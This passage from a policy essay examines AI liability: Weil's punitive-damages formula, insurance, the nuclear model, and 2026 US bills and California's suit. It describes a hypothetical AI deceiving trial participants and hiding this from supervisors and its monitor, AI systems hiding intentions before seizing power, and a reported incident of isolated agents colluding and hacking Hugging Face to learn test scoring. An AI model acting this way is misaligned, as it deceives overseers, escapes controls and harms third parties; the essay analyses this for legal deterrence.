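- EP measures how closely the uninsurable risk is tied to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
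- EA is the average of this measure over all the payable harms.

The last fraction, EP/EA, is the relative elasticity. It puts more of the charge on accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. An accident caused by an AI system deceiving its supervisors would probably carry more of the charge than one caused by bad cooking advice.

Weil illustrates the proposal with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough willing participants, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and the AI system monitoring it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million altogether. The jury finds that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $2 billion, which is divided among the 100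 participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. This would avoid giving injured people 200 times their losses, and it would not weaken deterrence, because the developer's incentives depend on how much it pays, not who receives the money.

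### Does the award charge for the whole risk?

The $2 billion award matches the risk only if the developer was certain to have to pay it. The following calculation is not Weil's. Suppose the relative elasticity is 1, and the developer knew when it released the system that the clinical-trial failure had only a 10% chance of happening and that no other payable harm was possible. The developer then expects to pay $200 million, a tenth of the $2 billion that the risk costs society.

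To charge for all of it, the court would have to award $20 billion. This is Polinsky and Shavell's rule again: $2 billion divided by the 10% chance of having to pay. Whether Weil's formula gives this result depends on the meaning of CT. He defines it as expected harm, but later says that estimating it is just a matter of working out how much payable harm the system has "actually done". The two meanings lead to very different awards:

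| Meaning of CT | CT | Award per plaintiff | Total award | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm actually done | $10 million | $20 million | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Harm expected at release | $1 million | $200 million | $20 billion | $2 billion |

The second meaning works for any number of possible accidents. Let accident i have probability pᵢ and cause payable harm Cᵢ, so that CT is the sum of the pᵢCᵢ. If relative elasticity is 1, the punitive award for accident i is N × Cᵢ/CT. Multiplying each award by its probability and adding the results gives N, so the developer's expected punitive damages equal the uninsurable harm it risks.

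Weil says developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, which requires the second meaning. But that makes CT much harder to estimate. A jury can add up the injuries in front of it, but to find the expected harm it must also decide how likely those injuries were and what other accidents might have happened instead.

The larger award may also be impossible to collect, which brings back the judgment-proof problem, and more so the rarer warning shots are. If the developer and its insurer can pay only $10 billion and the chance of a warning shot is 10%, the expected payment is at most $1 billion, half of what the developer should pay. If the chance is 1%, the full award would be $200 billion, but the expected payment would be at most $100 million.

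The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed about ten times compensatory damages. Weil's award is 200 times compensatory damages, and the full one would be 2,000 times. He thinks courts are unlikely to make such a change on their own, and notes that they never adopted Polinsky and Shavell's advice. He is more hopeful about legislation, which could also give companies the advance notice the Supreme Court wants them to have. The current version of his paper, due in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, still has punitive damages in its title.

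### Rare or suppressed warning shots

Weil replies that warning shots don't have to happen as long as developers expect that a dangerous system would probably cause a smaller accident before it caused a catastrophe. If that expectation makes them careful enough, they may never pay punitive damages. He expects such accidents because a system might have narrow goals and not try to avoid getting caught, or it might try to seize power before it was capable of succeeding.

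He accepts that his proposal would work badly if developers and insurers were confident there would be no warning shots. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face make it harder to believe that AI systems will never misbehave on a small scale. But the most worrying systems could hide their intentions until they were able to do great damage, and we may learn little about them from small accidents involving other systems.

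Developers might also prevent the warning shots without reducing the larger risk. After a case like the clinical trial, a developer could block its models from recruiting patients without changing their tendency to deceive people. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, acknowledges this problem in a reply to a reader and says it is why the formula should give a lot of weight to elasticity.

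The meaning of CT matters here as well. Suppose the developer halves the chance of the clinical-trial failure, to 5%, without making a catastrophe any less likely. If CT is the harm actually done, the award stays at $2 billion and the expected payment falls from $200 million to $100 million, so the developer gains by hiding the problem. If CT is expected harm, the award doubles to $40 billion and the expected payment stays at $2 billion, so the developer saves nothing on punitive damages if it can pay the full award. If it can't, its expected payment falls below $2 billion and it again gains by hiding the problem.

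### What juries would have to estimate

No one knows the probability of an AI catastrophe precisely. If one expert puts the risk in the clinical-trial case at 0.02% and another at 2%, N could be anything from $200 million to $20 billion. Weil suggests that safety researchers could narrow the range by testing models. For each way a model might cause a catastrophe, they would estimate whether the model is capable of it and, if so, how likely the model is to do it. Adding up the results would give a minimum for N, since the tests would miss some possibilities.

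Weil also points out that regulators have to estimate the same risks, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be. They do so earlier than a jury, which has seen how the system failed. The jury must still judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known beforehand.

Weil said on AXRP that juries could be quite inaccurate without spoiling the incentive, as long as they weren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This is only true of awards they can pay. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, which is also the most a developer can pay, and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $30 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer pays only $15 billion on average, because it pays the low award in full and goes bankrupt after paying $20 billion of the high one.

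A fixed formula would leave juries less discretion. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one that raises punitive damages for each item on a checklist of dangerous features that applies to the accident. Weil objects that the items aren't equally important and that many aren't yes-or-no questions. He would accept a statutory formula if its inputs were easier to estimate than those in his own, but he doesn't think anyone has found such a formula yet.

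### Liability and the search for risks

Ramakrishnan's most troubling objection is that liability discourages developers from finding out how dangerous their systems are. A company that tests its model and discovers a risk can cite the tests as evidence of care, but the tests are also evidence that the model can cause harm and that the company knew it, which could lead to punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make matters worse, even though victims would no longer have to prove fault, because they would still have to prove that the company's model caused their injury. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model for anyone to download. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can record what users do, but if attackers download it, victims may be unable to show which model the attackers used. This makes publishing the model,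 the more dangerous form of release, attractive under both strict liability and negligence. Under negligence, however, a jury might find the release itself careless, which gives the developer a reason to avoid it that strict liability does not add.

Weil's formula would give developers more reason to avoid testing, since a test that reveals a possible catastrophe could add billions to N. His definition of N partly prevents this by including what the developer should have known as well as what it did know, so skipping obvious tests wouldn't reduce the damages. But the jury would have to decide which tests were reasonable, which is the kind of question strict liability was supposed to avoid. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or independent experts need the power to check that developers are investigating the risks properly, whichever liability rule applies.

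### Mandatory insurance and the nuclear model

Another way to deal with judgment-proof companies is to stop them from operating until they or an insurer can cover the harm they might do. Shavell (2005) notes that a minimum asset requirement reduces the excessive activity of people who can't pay for that harm. In the five-run example, requiring assets of 200 would restore the full effect of strict liability, but it would also exclude an operator with only 80 whose first three runs were well worth doing. Insurance would let that operator continue.

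Weil would require AI developers to carry more insurance as their systems became more dangerous. Before training, the amount would depend on the abilities the developer expected the system to have, and before release it would depend on the abilities found in testing. A developer that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough money from investors to cover the risk itself would have to wait. Weil prefers this to an ordinary licence because the regulator would decide only how much cover a system needed, and the insurer would judge whether it was safe enough.

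Insurance makes the developer pay for risk immediately, through premiums, and helps when a developer is too optimistic about its own technology. But an insurer charges only for claims it expects to pay. If it expects no smaller accidents beforehand, and knows that nobody will collect after a catastrophe, it has little reason to charge more for a system that might cause one. An insurer that can't tell safe developers from dangerous ones will also charge both the same premium, which leaves neither with much reason to spend money on safety.

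The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 took a different approach to nuclear power. It limited the liability of American nuclear operators and required them to insure themselves up to the limit. The public bears most of the risk beyond it. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung suggested the Act as a possible model for AI, alongside safety regulation.

Weil rejects the comparison. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI systems, so developers need a financial reason to worry about the worst outcomes. A cap on liability removes that reason, just as a lack of assets does. In the five-run example, an operator with assets of 200 whose liability is capped at 80 behaves like one with assets of only 80.

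AI developers could adopt the nuclear system's shared fund without its limit on liability. After a serious accident at one nuclear plant, the operators of all the others contribute to the fund. This increases the money available to victims and gives each operator a reason to care about the safety of the rest. But if ten AI developers could each contribute $10 billion, their fund would cover only a tenth of the trillion-dollar catastrophe in Weil's example.

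## Judging a bill or lawsuit by what it makes developers pay for

American politicians of both parties want to make AI developers liable for harm, but their proposals would affect developers in different ways. Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does the developer pay for harm that due care would not have prevented? If not, the measure is a form of negligence, whatever its title.
2. Are the victims strangers or customers? Customers who know the risk can pay less or go elsewhere, but strangers can't.
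3. Does the developer or the user pay? Both affect the risk, so charging only one of them can leave the other with too little reason to be careful.
4. Are damages capped, or backed by insurance? A developer ignores any harm above the most it could have to pay.
5. Does anything else limit the activity level, such as a tax or a licence? If so, negligence may be enough.

We can apply the questions to three examples from the autumn of 2026: a draft bill in the House of Representatives, a bill from two senators, and a lawsuit by California. All three concern AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and the break-in at Hugging Face is a good test case for each.

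### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI confirmed that the break-in happened during internal testing and called it "unprecedented", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

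A person who did this would probably face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not bring such a charge under the current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI, thinks there is some room to argue otherwise. He says the first company whose agents did this could plead ignorance, but no company can after several incidents.

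The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on September 30 that victims might still have a civil case under state tort law. So OpenAI may owe damages even though the break-in exposes a gap in criminal law. Under ordinary negligence, it would owe them if a court found its precautions inadequate and the victim proved the other elements of negligence.

### The CLAIM Act draft

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7 (press release, via Targeted News Service). Members of Congress publish discussion drafts to get comments before introducing a bill.

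The draft would impose strict liability, because it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. On the first two questions, the draft is close to what Shavell's argument recommends, because it covers harm to strangers and makes developers pay for the harm that remains after due care.

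Suppose that even a well-isolated hacking test has a 1% chance of leading to a break-in that costs its victim $50 million. Under negligence, a careful developer ignores this risk. Under strict liability, each test costs the developer another $500,000 on average, so it would skip tests it values at less than that, or run them with weaker models. But testing a model for dangerous abilities can also benefit the public, and a developer that bears all the risk but gets only some of the benefit may test too little.

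The draft focuses on developers, which makes the third question harder. A user who doesn't pay for accidents has less reason to limit how often an agent runs, like the owner of a power mower whose manufacturer pays for every injury. But AI developers, unlike the mower's manufacturer, usually charge businesses by use, so they could add the expected cost of harm to the price of each task. Customers would then drop tasks that weren't worth the higher price. But the higher price wouldn't restrain careless users more than careful ones unless the developer could tell them apart. It also wouldn't affect the use of models that people download and run themselves.

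Insurance matters less for a harm like the Hugging Face break-in, which a company as large as OpenAI can pay for. For a catastrophe, strict liability without required insurance would run into the judgment-proof problem, because the developer couldn't pay the full damages however clearly the statute made it liable.

Ohm has recommended a narrower form of strict liability, which would apply to developers and deployers (the businesses that put a model to use) only when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). For other losses, he would let victims sue under the hacking law. His strict rule would cover an attack on a hospital that killed patients, but not the break-in at Hugging Face, where nobody was physically hurt.

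### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to close the gap in the hacking law with the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on October 1 that they had introduced the bill, but a day later LaCasse still described it as planned.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to add criminal and civil liability. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

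For developers, this is a negligence standard. A company with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under the bill, however many agents it ran and however much damage they did. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had earlier spoken of "reckless" design. A recklessness test would be even harder for a plaintiff to meet.

After the incidents of 2026, a leading developer could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, so most disputes would be about safeguards. The phrase "should have known" also means that a developer couldn't avoid liability just by not testing.

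Whether negligence restrains the activity level depends largely on what courts count as a safeguard. Stanciuc describes the bill as requiring reasonable limits on models' hacking skills, which could include not training a model to hack so well. A court that read the bill this way would review how capable a model should be, so negligence would restrain part of the activity level. Negligence would not have this effect if courts looked only at isolation and monitoring.

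The criminal penalties could matter more than the civil ones. Murphy has said that executives might go to prison, and that threat could make them take care even when their company has too little money to pay damages. But executives who don't know exactly what a court will consider reasonable may take more care than is efficient, or avoid useful work on computer security. The extra care would also discourage activity a little by making it more expensive, as in Shavell's result on raising the standard of due care.

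### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, which is an allegation of poor care. It would be alleging too much activity if it argued that OpenAI shouldn't have run 1,200 agents in a hacking test, or shouldn't have trained agents so capable of hacking, however well it isolated them.

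The second and third questions are easy to answer here. Hugging Face was a third party, not a customer that had accepted the test's risks. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so it can't blame someone else's instructions.

A court could rule against OpenAI just for failing to isolate its agents, so a win for California wouldn't settle whether negligence covers the activity level. The court would have to choose between Weil's view of negligence and Ramakrishnan's only if OpenAI proved that its isolation was as good as anyone knew how to make it.

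The plaintiff is also a state, not the company that suffered the break-in. Shavell's results depend on the injurer paying an amount equal to the harm, but the penalties a state collects may be much larger or smaller. A state can also ask a judge to order a company to change how it operates. An order to stop certain tests until isolation improved would limit activity directly, even in a case about poor care.

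### Other measures

The Trump administration prefers existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. The existing law he would rely on is mostly negligence, although his statement sounds like strict liability. It is also unclear who would pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on how to divide responsibility between developers and users, or on how careful developers must be. The Fulcrum describes a proposed federal framework under which developers would not be liable for misuse by third parties, so the price of a model would not reflect one of its main risks.

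Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law because norms for AI are still forming. Weil wrote *The Case for AI Liability* partly in reply to him. Unsettled norms are a bigger problem for negligence than for strict liability, because a court deciding a negligence claim needs some idea of normal precautions to judge whether a developer fell short.

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft Senate bill, would create a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the bill would override some state AI laws but let states give more protection than the federal rule. A bill like this can weaken liability as well as add to it, so its overall effect depends partly on which state laws would survive.

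A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, addresses the fifth question instead. It would require developers to be able to shut down their models immediately, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to stop or slow a model. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the bill.

| Measure | Status | Does a careful developer pay? | Also relevant |
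|---|---|---|---|
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Senate discussion draft, March 2026 | probably not | covers developers and deployers |
| Trump administration's approach | policy as of October 2026 | only where existing law is already strict | unclear whether developer or user pays |
| AI Kill Switch Act | introduced in the House, July 2026 | not a liability rule | limits activity directly |
| Rhode Island Senate Bill 358 | introduced in 2025 | yes | covers injuries to people who weren't using the model |
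| Future of Life Institute's model bill | published July 2026 | yes, for catastrophic harm | covers only the most powerful systems |
| EU's revised Product Liability Directive | member states must apply it from December 9, 2026 | only if the product was defective | no cap; only individuals can claim |

Someone who asked only the first question would miss a weakness in the model bill. The bill applies strict liability to catastrophic harm, the kind of harm a company is least likely to be able to pay for. If the threshold for "catastrophic" is high, smaller accidents that a company could pay for would remain under negligence.

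The EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It lets individuals claim for injury, damage to their property and loss of personal data, even if they never bought the product. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because only individuals can.

### When strict product liability works like negligence

The EU directive is part of product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. Lawyers often call this liability strict because the victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The victim must still prove a defect, though, and the proof required depends on the kind of defect.

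A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. The manufacturer pays even if its quality control was excellent, so liability for manufacturing defects really is strict.

A design defect affects every unit. American courts used to apply strict liability to design defects too, but the Restatement (Third)'s 1998 volume on products recommends weighing a design's risks against its usefulness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that this is closer to negligence. The plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm.

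In the five-run example, a court weighing risk against usefulness would not require the further precaution, which costs 1.25 and prevents only 1 of harm. An operator selling a product without that precaution would owe nothing for the remaining harm, so it would do a fourth run, as it would under negligence.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, shows how much the definition of a defect matters. A plaintiff can claim that a design was defective because a reasonable alternative existed, or argue that it was "manifestly unreasonable", according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The second argument could cover the release of a model that nobody knew how to make safer, though the word "manifestly" probably limits it to extreme cases, such as a drug that nobody should take.

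The bill also replaces "manufacturing" with "development or process used to produce". Developers don't intend their agents to break into other companies, so a plaintiff might argue that an agent that does so departs from its intended design, as the cracked bottle did. If courts agreed, liability for many AI malfunctions would be strict in practice. The developer would reply that every copy of the model was the same and behaved as its training had made it behave, so any defect was in the design.

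Contracts can change who ultimately pays. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts with business customers to push liability onto smaller companies, which can hardly test or fix the underlying model. The table of contents of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* lists a title on "unconscionable liability limitations" and separate sections on developer and deployer liability.

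European courts will treat a product as defective if it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive makes a defect easier to prove, since courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect, for instance after an obvious malfunction. But a manufacturer can generally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. Where it applies, developers don't pay for harm from risks that nobody could yet detect, which are among the risks Weil most wants them to consider.

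### Taxing the activity instead

Shavell noted that negligence could also produce the right level of activity if the government taxed the activity. Negligence would make people take care, and the tax would charge them for the harm that remains. In the five-run example, a tax of 2 per run leaves the operator with profits of 7, 4 and 1 on the first three runs and a loss of 1 on the fourth. The operator therefore stops after three runs, as under strict liability, and welfare is 12.

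The tax doesn't have to be exact. With any tax between 1 and 3, the operator here does three runs. A tax of 4 would stop the operator after two, and welfare would be 11, the same as with no tax.

A licence could also limit the operator to three runs, but officials would have to know what each run was worth. With a tax, officials need to know only the harm, and the operator decides which runs are worth paying the tax for.

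A flat tax does little to encourage safety research, though. If a new technique reduced the remaining harm from 2 to 0.5, a strictly liable operator would save 1.5 on every run. An operator paying the tax would save nothing until officials noticed the improvement and lowered the rate. A tax on computing power would have this problem, because it would be the same for a safe model and a dangerous one that took equally long to train on the same machines.

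A tax on risk itself would avoid this, but Weil thinks it impractical because the government would have to estimate how dangerous each system was before it had caused any harm. As he explained on AXRP, AI creates risks for third parties that the price of the product doesn't reflect. Liability can put those risks into the price without an official estimate, because developers make their own forecasts and a court measures the harm after it happens.

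This objection is strong for harms that companies can pay for, but weaker for catastrophes, because Weil's punitive damages also require someone to estimate the risk. In his clinical-trial example, disagreement among experts would make the right tax as uncertain as the right award. A jury would at least have the evidence from a warning shot, and would have to estimate the risk only for systems that had caused one. To set a tax, the government would need an estimate for every system, but it could collect the tax before release, even if no warning shot came.
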